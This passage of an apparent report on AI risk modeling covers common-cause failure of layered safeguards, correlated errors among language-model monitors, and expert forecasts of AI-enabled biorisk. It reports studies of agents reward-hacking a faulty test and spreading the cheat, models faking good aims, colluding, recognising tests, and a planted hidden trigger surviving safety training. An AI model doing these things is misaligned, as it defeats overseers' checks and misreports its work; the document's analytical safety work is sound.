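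The beta factor also works best for components that are nearly identical. Suppose testing fails 40% of the time and monitoring 50%, and a tenth of each measure's failures are attributed to a shared cause. That cause would then have a probability of 4% based on testing and 5% based on monitoring, but a single event can't have both. For AI, the beta factor suits near copies, such as several monitors built on one language model. For measures as different as testing and supply screening, the shared cause needs to be modeled explicitly as its own event.

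### Three layers that share a tenth of their failures

Suppose an attack has to get past three layers of protection, each of which fails with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Now let β be 10%, so that the shared cause has a probability of 0.01 and each layer fails for its own reasons with probability 0.09:

P(all three fail) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09³ = 0.0107

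This is about eleven times the independent figure, even though nine tenths of each layer's failures are still its own. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk, and the importance measures reflect this:

| Event | Probability | RAW | RRW | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 0.01 | 93 | 14.7 | 0.93 |
| Independent failure of any one layer | 0.09 | 1.7 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

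If a developer halves the probability that one layer fails independently, from 0.09 to 0.045, the risk falls by only about 3%, from 0.0107 to 0.0104. It would fall by half if all failures were independent. Halving the probability of the shared cause instead would cut the risk by 47%.

A shared cause also reduces the value of a whole layer. If failures are independent, adding the third layer cuts the risk by 90%. With the shared cause, the first two layers fail together 1.8% of the time, and adding the third lowers this to 1.07%, a cut of 40%. An advocate who tests the third layer alone may correctly find that it stops nine attacks in ten, but would overstate its effect by claiming that it cuts the risk by 90%.

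A fourth layer of the same kind, exposed to the same cause of failure, would cut the risk by a further 6%. A much weaker layer that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it by 50%. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions from existing ones, even over techniques that fail less often.

### Where the industrial values come from

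Engineers first took beta factors mostly from expert judgement. A method that Humphreys published in 1987 scores eight features of a plant's design, operation and environment, and converts the scores into a beta factor between 0.01% and 30%. A checklist of about 40 questions in the international standard IEC 61508 gives 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

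Hauge and colleagues checked such values against some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. Of 795 dangerous failures that automatic checks hadn't detected, 211 were part of common-cause events. The beta factors they recommend run from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. They conclude that earlier calculations for systems with backups may have been too optimistic. The values are averages, however, and some installations had no common-cause events for types of equipment that had many elsewhere.

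Values for nuclear equipment can be lower. For one group of motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues give a generic estimate that 1.07% of failure events disable both pumps in a pair. Since each such event counts as two pump failures, about 2% of individual failures are shared. For environmental causes, such as heat or debris, the estimate rises to 3.5% of events, so a single average can hide large differences between causes.

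Even this industry is running short of data. US plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001, but only about three a year between 2017 and 2020. Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make the estimates harder to produce.

AI safety has no comparable records, so an analyst who borrows a beta factor from machinery should show how much the answer depends on it. For the three layers:

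| β | All three layers fail | Multiple of the independent figure | Cut in risk from the third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 2 | 82% |
| 5% | 0.0059 | 6 | 58% |
| 10% | 0.0107 | 11 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.0205 | 21 | 22% |
| 50% | 0.0501 | 50 | 4% |

The values for valves and pumps alone cover most of the range in this table. Two people who agree on how often the third layer fails may therefore still disagree about whether it cuts the risk by four fifths or by one fifth, because they assume different values of β.

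### Programs that fail together

Machine parts wear out, often at different times. Software fails where its design is wrong, so the gains from duplicating hardware don't automatically carry over to it, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out. AI safeguards are largely software and procedures, so software is the closer comparison.

N-version programming is an approach to reliable software in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification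 and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

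Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that the angle can also be 180.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three former students objected that the programmers had not followed a rigorous process. Their own study found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 detected before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had not tested for independence. Voting depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and in Knight and Leveson's experiment, faults that looked unrelated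 often made programs do so. A NASA-led study, in which one of the critics took part, then collected the same type of data from 20 programs and reached the same conclusion.

In the UCLA data, further tests after acceptance found five faults, two of them identical. The sample is tiny, but it is consistent with a suggestion from the original experiment that testing removes one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones. If so, improving each layer separately could raise β, because a larger share of the remaining failures would be common to several layers.

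Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. On average, a vote among three of the 27 programs failed on about 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for a single program. This is a fifteen- to twentyfold reduction, but it would have been several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small problem and that the result might not extend to others.

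Showing that safeguards fail independently gets harder as the claimed reliability rises. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Anyone claiming that a stack of AI safeguards fails once in a billion cases would face the same problem, since nobody can run enough tests to see how often the safeguards fail together.

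### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again. Developers can also use one model to monitor another, or have several models vote. How much this helps depends on whether the models make mistakes on different cases.

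*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement is substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, as we would expect if the errors come from how the models are built. It is also higher between more accurate models. Using a monitor from a different company should therefore help, but the advantage may shrink as models improve.

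In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Less accurate models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of those right answers will be lucky guesses. A monitoring system might therefore catch more if it raised an alarm whenever any model flagged a problem, but it would also raise more false alarms.

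Correlations between AI models' errors vary a lot from task to task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared which of 500 practical calculations five models got right, and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier studies of human forecasters, who answered different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the 0.77 may reflect events that no forecaster could have predicted, which push everyone's errors in the same direction.

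A correlation r between two measures that each fail with probability q translates into a joint failure rate:

P(both fail) = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of incidents will both miss 1%. With the ORCA correlations, they both miss between 4.4% and 6.9%, which implies a β of roughly 40% to 65%, well above the values for industrial equipment. These correlations come from arithmetic problems rather than attempts to escape control, so the figures can't simply go into the tree. Still, they are reason to expect evidence of independence from anyone who multiplies the miss rates of two language models together.

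### Cheating that spreads from one agent to the next

AI agents that work in teams can also fail in a cascade. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by using a forbidden trick. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

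When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared file of its teammates' earlier submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If two agents each cheat 4% of the time, independence implies that both cheat in 0.16% of cases. But if the second sees the first one's accepted cheat, both cheat in about 3.8% of cases (0.04 × 0.94). Testing the agents separately and multiplying the results would therefore underestimate the chance that both cheat by a factor of more than twenty.

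An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats still went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that a rejected cheat still shows them how. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejecting the cheats. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating by the last round on the first problem if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

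The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also didn't always carry over to the next problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate of cheating was 39%. No agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

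Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't give a rate for real deployments. But they are good evidence for the mechanism, because Vaid changed only what the agents saw. A beta factor would represent this mechanism poorly because the order of events matters. An analyst could use a network with an arrow from one agent's failure to the next. The obvious defence is to remove the coupling factor by keeping rejected work out of the shared file.

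### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai ask which conditions would defeat several alignment techniques at once. They consider seven techniques:

- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *AI feedback* uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
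- *Debate* has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and then trains stronger ones on the results.

A failure mode, in their sense, is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The table shows which techniques they consider prone to each one, with a question mark where they are undecided:

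| Failure mode | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't bear the cost of safety | – | – | – | ? | – | prone | prone |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | prone | prone | prone | prone | – | ? | – |
| Models learn early on to fake good aims | prone | prone | prone | – | prone | – | – |
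| AI systems collude | – | prone | prone | prone | – | ? | – |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other behaviour | prone | prone | prone | prone | – | – | – |
| Judging a task is hardly easier than doing it | prone | prone | prone | prone | – | – | – |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | – | prone |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share the same six failure modes, and human feedback has five of the six. These are also the cheap techniques that fit most easily into the way companies already train models. Combining them adds layers of protection that can fail for nearly the same reasons. Dangerous generalisation affects six of the seven techniques, so Dung and Mai regard it as one of the most pressing research problems.

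Among the affordable techniques, debate and representation engineering complement each other best, because the only failure mode they share in the table is dangerous generalisation. Debate might expose a model that fakes good aims, which representation engineering may miss. Representation engineering, unlike debate, doesn't depend on a person being able to judge the answers. Two measures could do better than independent ones if each reliably worked where the other failed. But when Dung and Mai wrote, nobody had shown that debate works in a frontier model, and they say that combining the two techniques needs much more research.

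Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but both are expensive, and they won't protect anyone if no developer adopts them. Their entries in the table are also less settled than they look. Dung and Mai say in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that extreme capabilities are a failure mode for Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". It rests on argument rather than experiment, and neither of its lists is exhaustive. It gives no probabilities for the failure modes, so counting the modes two techniques share doesn't give a beta factor. Two techniques that share six unlikely modes may fail together less often than two that share one likely mode. The analysis also leaves out testing, monitoring and governance, which are the measures in the example tree that might catch a failure of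 training.

### Which causes could AI measures share?

At least three causes could defeat several of the example's measures at once, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Shared cause | Measures it could defeat | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One way of training models | Model safeguards, and any testing or monitoring that relies on similar models | Measurements of shared errors, one experiment on hidden behaviour |
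| One developer under competitive pressure | Model safeguards, testing, monitoring | Argument about incentives |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Model safeguards, monitoring by the developer | Clear mechanism, no measured frequency |

Of the possible common causes of failure, a shared training method has the strongest case. Besides the finding that models from one developer make similar errors, Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a certain trigger. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and training against attacks did not reliably remove it, even together. The experiment shows that several techniques can fail to remove the same problem, but not how often they would fail on one that nobody had planted.

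Dung and Mai argue that under competitive pressure, the more performance a developer has to give up for safety, the stronger its economic incentive to skip the safety measure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a race makes the developer in the example cut so many corners that its safeguards, testing and monitoring all fail, and that their overall failure rates remain 30%, 40% and 50%. The total risk rises only from 4.94% to 5.20%. The misuse route stays at 3%, because suppliers still screen orders, and the loss-of-control route rises from 2% to 2.33%. Preventing the race would cut the total risk to 3.67%, a reduction of 29%. If the tree has no event for the race, a law or agreement that prevented the race would get no credit.

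Theft can clearly defeat several measures at once, since people who run their own copy of a model can remove its safeguards and avoid the developer's monitoring. None of the studies above estimates how often theft would happen. If the attackers in the misuse route already had a stolen copy, only screening could stop them, and the route's probability would rise from 3% to 10%. Attackers may also deliberately look for such shared weaknesses, in which case a beta factor estimated from accidents would be too low.

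In all three cases, supply screening may keep working because it is run by different organisations and doesn't depend on how the model behaves. That separation would disappear if suppliers began screening orders with the same developer's model.

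## Where would the numbers come from, and how good are they?

To replace the example's invented numbers with real ones, an analyst needs to know the probability of every basic event and how each safety measure changes it. Jackson and colleagues sort the possible evidence into incident records, experiments such as tests of AI models, and expert judgement. They would like analysts to combine all three, but consider finding a principled way to do so an open problem.

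### Incident records

An insurer can check a model of flood risk against past floods. Nobody can do the same for an AI catastrophe, and a record without catastrophes gives only limited information about the risk. Terrorists, for instance, have never caused an epidemic, and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of only nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. If the annual probability of a terrorist epidemic is p, the probability of fifty years without one is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 6%. Fifty years without an epidemic are therefore only weak evidence against an annual risk of a few per cent. The experts whose forecasts appear below put the annual risk of an epidemic from all human causes at about 0.3%.

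A record like this can't show what a safety measure achieves either. If a measure halved an annual risk of 0.3%, we would expect about three epidemics in a thousand years without it and one or two with it.

Records are more useful for frequent events lower in the tree, such as ordinary cyberattacks. SaferAI uses past frequencies and case studies to estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed without AI, then estimates how much AI adds. But incident reports often omit which AI tools the attackers used, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role even when other sources confirm it. Comparing attacks with and without AI will also get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because few attacks will be made without it.

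Records of a safeguard's performance can make it look better than it is, because some of its failures are never discovered. Suppose suppliers receive 100 dangerous orders and stop 50, but only ten of the 50 misses are ever discovered. The records then show ten failures in 60 known cases, a failure rate of 17% instead of 50%. With that rate in the example tree, screening would appear to cut the total risk by 62% instead of 37%. Suppliers can avoid this bias by placing test orders, because they know how many of those orders were dangerous.

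### From a test score to a change in risk

A developer can test a model with and without a safeguard, but the difference in scores doesn't measure how much the safeguard reduces risk. Suppose that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training data lowers its score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%.

This filtering lowers the score by a ninth and doubles the proportion of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%. Neither figure is a relative risk reduction, which also depends on the rest of the tree. Suppose the score is the probability of completing one step of an attack. If the attack has ten such steps and the attacker gets one try at each, the probability of completing all ten falls from 35% to 11%, a cut of more than two thirds. If the attack has one step and the attacker gets two tries, the probability of completing it falls from 99% to 96%, a cut of 3%.

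The score may also be a poor guide to the step itself. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that models can recognise tests, that developers can game them, and that a test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum. Jackson and colleagues regard such tests as better evidence that a capability exists than of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow.

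A randomised trial gives more direct evidence about the risk because it measures what people can do with and without AI. The nonprofit Active Site ran one in 2025 in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 6.6% of the group with only the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group that could also use AI models, some of them with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

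The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to five people and four. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial was too small to rule out that AI nearly tripled the novices' success rate. But if the models really gave novices no advantage on these tasks, stopping the models from helping them would have achieved nothing, however reliably safeguards did it.

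Even a clear result from such a trial could not be converted directly into a change in risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeed, compared with 5% of those without. Given that result, the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. By these figures, a safeguard that removed the whole advantage from AI would reduce novices' success rate by 80% but the risk by only 57%.

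Righetti's model of attacks by individuals or very small groups shows why the number of people able to make a dangerous virus and the probability of an epidemic can rise by different amounts. In one scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps with planning an attack. The number of people able to make such a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Most of the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than the biology PhDs who could already make such a virus. Righetti also assumes that more graduates would try if they knew AI could help them, and a test of laboratory skill can't measure that effect.

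### What experts expect from safeguards against epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked people directly how much safety measures would reduce risk. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives these medians for the experts:

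| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards and screening lower the risk in this scenario by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. AI had raised the risk by 0.95 points, from 0.3% to 1.25%. An advocate could therefore describe the reduction as 68% of the total risk or as 89% of the risk that AI added.

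The measures cut the added risk by 89% only if they leave the baseline risk of 0.3% unchanged. This is doubtful, because screening DNA orders would also stop some people who don't use AI. If the measures lowered the baseline to 0.2%, for instance, 0.1 percentage points of the reduction would have nothing to do with AI. The other 0.75 points would be 79% of the risk AI added.

A ratio of two medians may not describe what anyone in the survey believes. Here are three invented experts whose medians match those of the study:

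| Expert | Risk without the measures | Risk with the measures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| B | 1.25% | 0.2% | 84% |
| C | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| Median of the column | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% |

Comparing the experts' median risks with and without the measure gives a 68% reduction, and comparing their mean risks gives 32%, but two of the three experts expect only 20%. To report what a typical expert thinks a measure does, an analyst should calculate the reduction for each expert and then take the median.

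The 0.4% also covers several measures. On the AI side, the experts assumed that the law would require the most advanced models' weights to be kept private and that developers would protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around their refusals). On the supply side, they assumed that major economies would require DNA companies to screen both customers and orders. Dividing the 0.85 points between the two sides would require knowing what the experts expect from each side alone.

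Suppose they expected a risk of 0.8% with only the AI measures and 0.7% with only the screening. The AI measures would then remove 0.45 percentage points if added first and 0.3 if added last, and screening would remove 0.55 if added first and 0.4 if added last. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives the AI measures 0.375 points, or 44% of the credit, and screening 0.475 points, or 56%. These two forecasts are invented, but a survey could collect real ones with only two extra questions.

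### From experts' guesses to an interval

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a more elaborate way to use experts, which SaferAI developed for cyberattacks. SaferAI takes a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), ranks the tasks by difficulty, and picks about five. For each one, experts consider a model that can reliably solve that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate the probability that an attacker with access to this model would complete a particular step of an attack. Connecting these estimates gives a curve that converts benchmark results into probabilities.

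An analyst could use such a curve to estimate the effect of filtering a model's training data if the filtered model fails only at the hardest tasks. But a filter that removed knowledge of one kind of attack might make the model fail at some easy tasks and some hard ones. The experts' answers would then not apply, because the experts assumed a model that solves every task up to a certain difficulty.

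The experts first make their estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value is within the range. SaferAI uses this sequence because it reduces overconfidence. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

To test its review process, SaferAI gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which it had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was very small, with only one reviewer and three false figures.

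SaferAI also tried replacing the human experts with a language model playing five different specialists. The model's estimates closely followed the trends and reasoning of one of two human groups. Jackson and colleagues warn that this approach is circular, because the system estimating the risk is the same kind as the system being assessed. They add that groups of human experts disagree with each other, so it is uncertain what the model's estimates should be compared against.

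The next step is to turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities such as the number of attacks, it uses the PERT distribution, whose mean depends on the minimum a, the most likely value m and the maximum b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

For a minimum of 2 attacks a year, a most likely value of 5 and a maximum of 20, the mean is 7. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above that value than below it.

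A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates the risk. Many runs give a distribution for the total risk. Using one expert per run matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too.

To get an interval for a safety measure's share, the analyst can calculate the risk twice in each run, with and without the measure, and record the relative reduction. When there are only a few possibilities, it is easier to list them all. Suppose the analyst of the example tree is unsure how often supply screening fails and how likely a developer is to train a model with dangerous aims. Each has three possible values, with a probability of 50% for the middle one and 25% for each of the others, and the two are independent.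 The relative risk reduction from screening is then:

| Probability of a model with dangerous aims | Screening fails 30% of the time | Screening fails 50% of the time | Screening fails 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66% | 47% | 28% |
| 10% | 52% | 37% | 22% |
| 50% | 25% | 18% | 11% |

The median is 37%, as before, and leaving out the lowest and highest tenths of the distribution gives an interval from 18% to 52%. The probability that screening cuts the risk by at least a quarter is 62.5%. (The bottom left figure is slightly below 25% before rounding.)

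This interval would stay wide even with better data on screening. If suppliers knew that screening failed exactly half the time, the reduction could still be anywhere from 18% to 47%, because nobody would know how much of the risk came from loss of control. Advocates of screening who want a more precise figure may need to fund research on loss of control, which screening does nothing to prevent.

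The risks with and without screening should be compared within the same run, because the assumed probability of a model with dangerous aims varies between runs. In the example, the total risk ranges from 6.4% to 15.4% without screening and from 2.2% to 13.8% with it. Comparing the highest risk with screening to the lowest without it would wrongly suggest that screening might more than double the risk.

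Intervals for real risks can be far wider. When Righetti asked six experts and five forecasters to review the bioterrorism model, the median 90% range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to make a virus, two for the annual probability of an epidemic and three for the expected deaths. Some reviewers' ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap.

SaferAI acknowledges that its intervals describe the experts' uncertainty about the average outcome, not how much actual outcomes vary around that average. If a few extreme events cause most of the damage, the method will probably underestimate the total risk, so SaferAI recommends modelling such events separately.

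### How good are the forecasters?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe, but the laboratory trial offered a way to score forecasts of something on the route to one. Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what proportion of novices would complete the three core tasks. The median forecasts were as follows:

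| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. The virologists were furthest away, despite their knowledge of laboratory work. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one result.

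For estimating shares, however, the ratio between the columns matters more than the individual success rates. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third. The virologists were therefore closer on this point, although their estimates of both success rates were much too high. These are again ratios of medians, so they may not match what individual forecasters expected. But someone can predict a risk badly and still predict fairly well how much a change would affect it, and a single accuracy score could hide this.

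The forecasters changed their views of the wider risk only a little after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change may be reasonable, since the trial tested only novices, and only some of what an attack would require.

The forecasters started out very far apart, however. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the probability of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. Parry and colleagues found much closer agreement the second time. By then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so they may have moved closer to the group without becoming more accurate.

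### Checking a model that has no outcomes

Jackson and colleagues consider how to justify using an AI risk model that nobody can compare with actual catastrophes. Since waiting for the catastrophes would defeat the purpose, they suggest checking parts of the model, for example by comparing its estimates with the results of randomised trials. After the laboratory trial, an analyst who had assumed that AI would more than double novices' success, as the median forecasts implied, would have reason to lower that estimate, but would have learned nothing about how often suppliers miss dangerous orders.

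Another check is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. If a large change in one probability barely affects the total, an error in that probability does little harm. Analysts can also test whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model can pass both checks and still be wrong about the world, because the checks show only whether its results are stable.

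Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which makes their results look more certain than they are. Jackson and colleagues say analysts can rarely justify this assumption. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If an expert underestimates how capable AI is, their estimates for both steps will be too low.

Suppose a risk is the product of five lognormally distributed quantities, each with a 90% interval from half to twice its median. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the product's 90% interval runs from about a fifth of its median to about five times its median. If all five errors go in the same direction, the interval runs from 1/32 of the median to 32 times the median.

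Modelling the connections between inputs properly takes a lot of information, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs form ten pairs, and ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues see this as a practical reason to keep models small.

Connections between inputs can also make a share more certain. If more capable AI doubled the probability of both routes in the example tree, the total risk would nearly double, but the relative reduction from screening would stay close to 37%, because the share depends mostly on the routes' relative sizes. Treating the two routes as independent would therefore overestimate the uncertainty about screening's share and underestimate the uncertainty about the total risk.

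This is one way that models could produce the same ranking of measures but different estimates of the size of the risk. Jackson and colleagues think a shared ranking may be more useful for decisions than absolute accuracy. If several models with different assumptions rank intervention A above B and B above C, a funder can act on that ranking without knowing which model estimates the total risk correctly.

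The ranking is not always that stable, though. In the example tree, screening and testing before release each cut the risk by 37%. If the probability of a model with dangerous aims is 2% instead of 10%, screening cuts the risk by 47% and testing by 15%. If it is 50%, the order reverses, and screening cuts the risk by 18% and testing by 53%. Rankings of measures on different routes depend on the relative size of the routes, which people disagree about. Comparing two measures on the same route is more reliable, because the one that fails less often has the higher RAW, whatever the route's size.

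### How quickly an estimate expires

According to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts and forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Most thought AI would not match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025.

The experts had forecast that this result would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. A safety measure that halved the risk would then remove 0.75 percentage points instead of 0.15. If there are other routes to catastrophe, the measure's relative reduction in total risk changes too. In the example tree, screening reduces total risk by 37%, but this rises to 47% if the misuse route becomes five times as likely.

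Later evidence gives reason not to update so mechanically. The participants in the laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, and still got no measurable help. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed around the time of the trial put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, not 1.5%. They were a different group, and their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable. But people's forecasts of how a test result would change their views evidently don't reliably predict what other forecasters will think once the result is in.

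The trial's results are also becoming outdated, because the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those the novices used. Workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model not only on fixed dates but also when important evidence changes, such as when a developer releases a much more capable AI model or someone documents a new kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues propose keeping a list of the assumptions behind each number and the evidence for them. Anyone who reads that screening cuts the risk by 37% could then see which models and test results the figure depends on, and recalculate it when one of them is out of date.

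## Do the estimates hold when someone is trying to defeat the measures?

A supplier can place test orders to learn how often its staff miss a dangerous one. But if attackers find out which suppliers check carefully and order from the others, that failure rate no longer applies to the attackers' orders. Fault trees come from engineering, where a pump breaks down at some rate regardless of the consequences. Attackers choose which measures to confront based on the defences, so adding or removing one measure can change probabilities elsewhere in the tree.

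### Attackers who choose their route

Suppose attackers can try one of two routes to the same catastrophe. The first succeeds 30% of the time and the second 25%. If attackers pick a route at random, an attempt succeeds 27.5% of the time. Closing the first route lowers this to 12.5%, a 55% reduction, because half of the attackers still try that route and fail.

If attackers know which route is better, they all take the first and succeed 30% of the time. Once that route closes, they switch to the second and succeed 25% of the time, so the same measure now cuts the risk by only 17%.

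| | Success rate if attackers pick at random | Success rate if attackers pick the better open route |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 27.5% | 30% |
| First route closed | 12.5% | 25% |
| Second route closed | 15% | 30% |
| Both routes closed | 0% | 0% |

If attackers pick a route at random, closing the first route removes 15 percentage points of risk and closing the second removes 12.5, which add up to the full 27.5. If attackers choose their route deliberately, closing the first removes 5 points, closing the second removes none, and closing both removes 30. A funder who assessed the two proposals separately might therefore reject both, although together they eliminate the risk.

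The funder would not learn this from the Shapley value, because it gives the first closure a similar share of the credit whether attackers choose (58%) or pick at random (55%).

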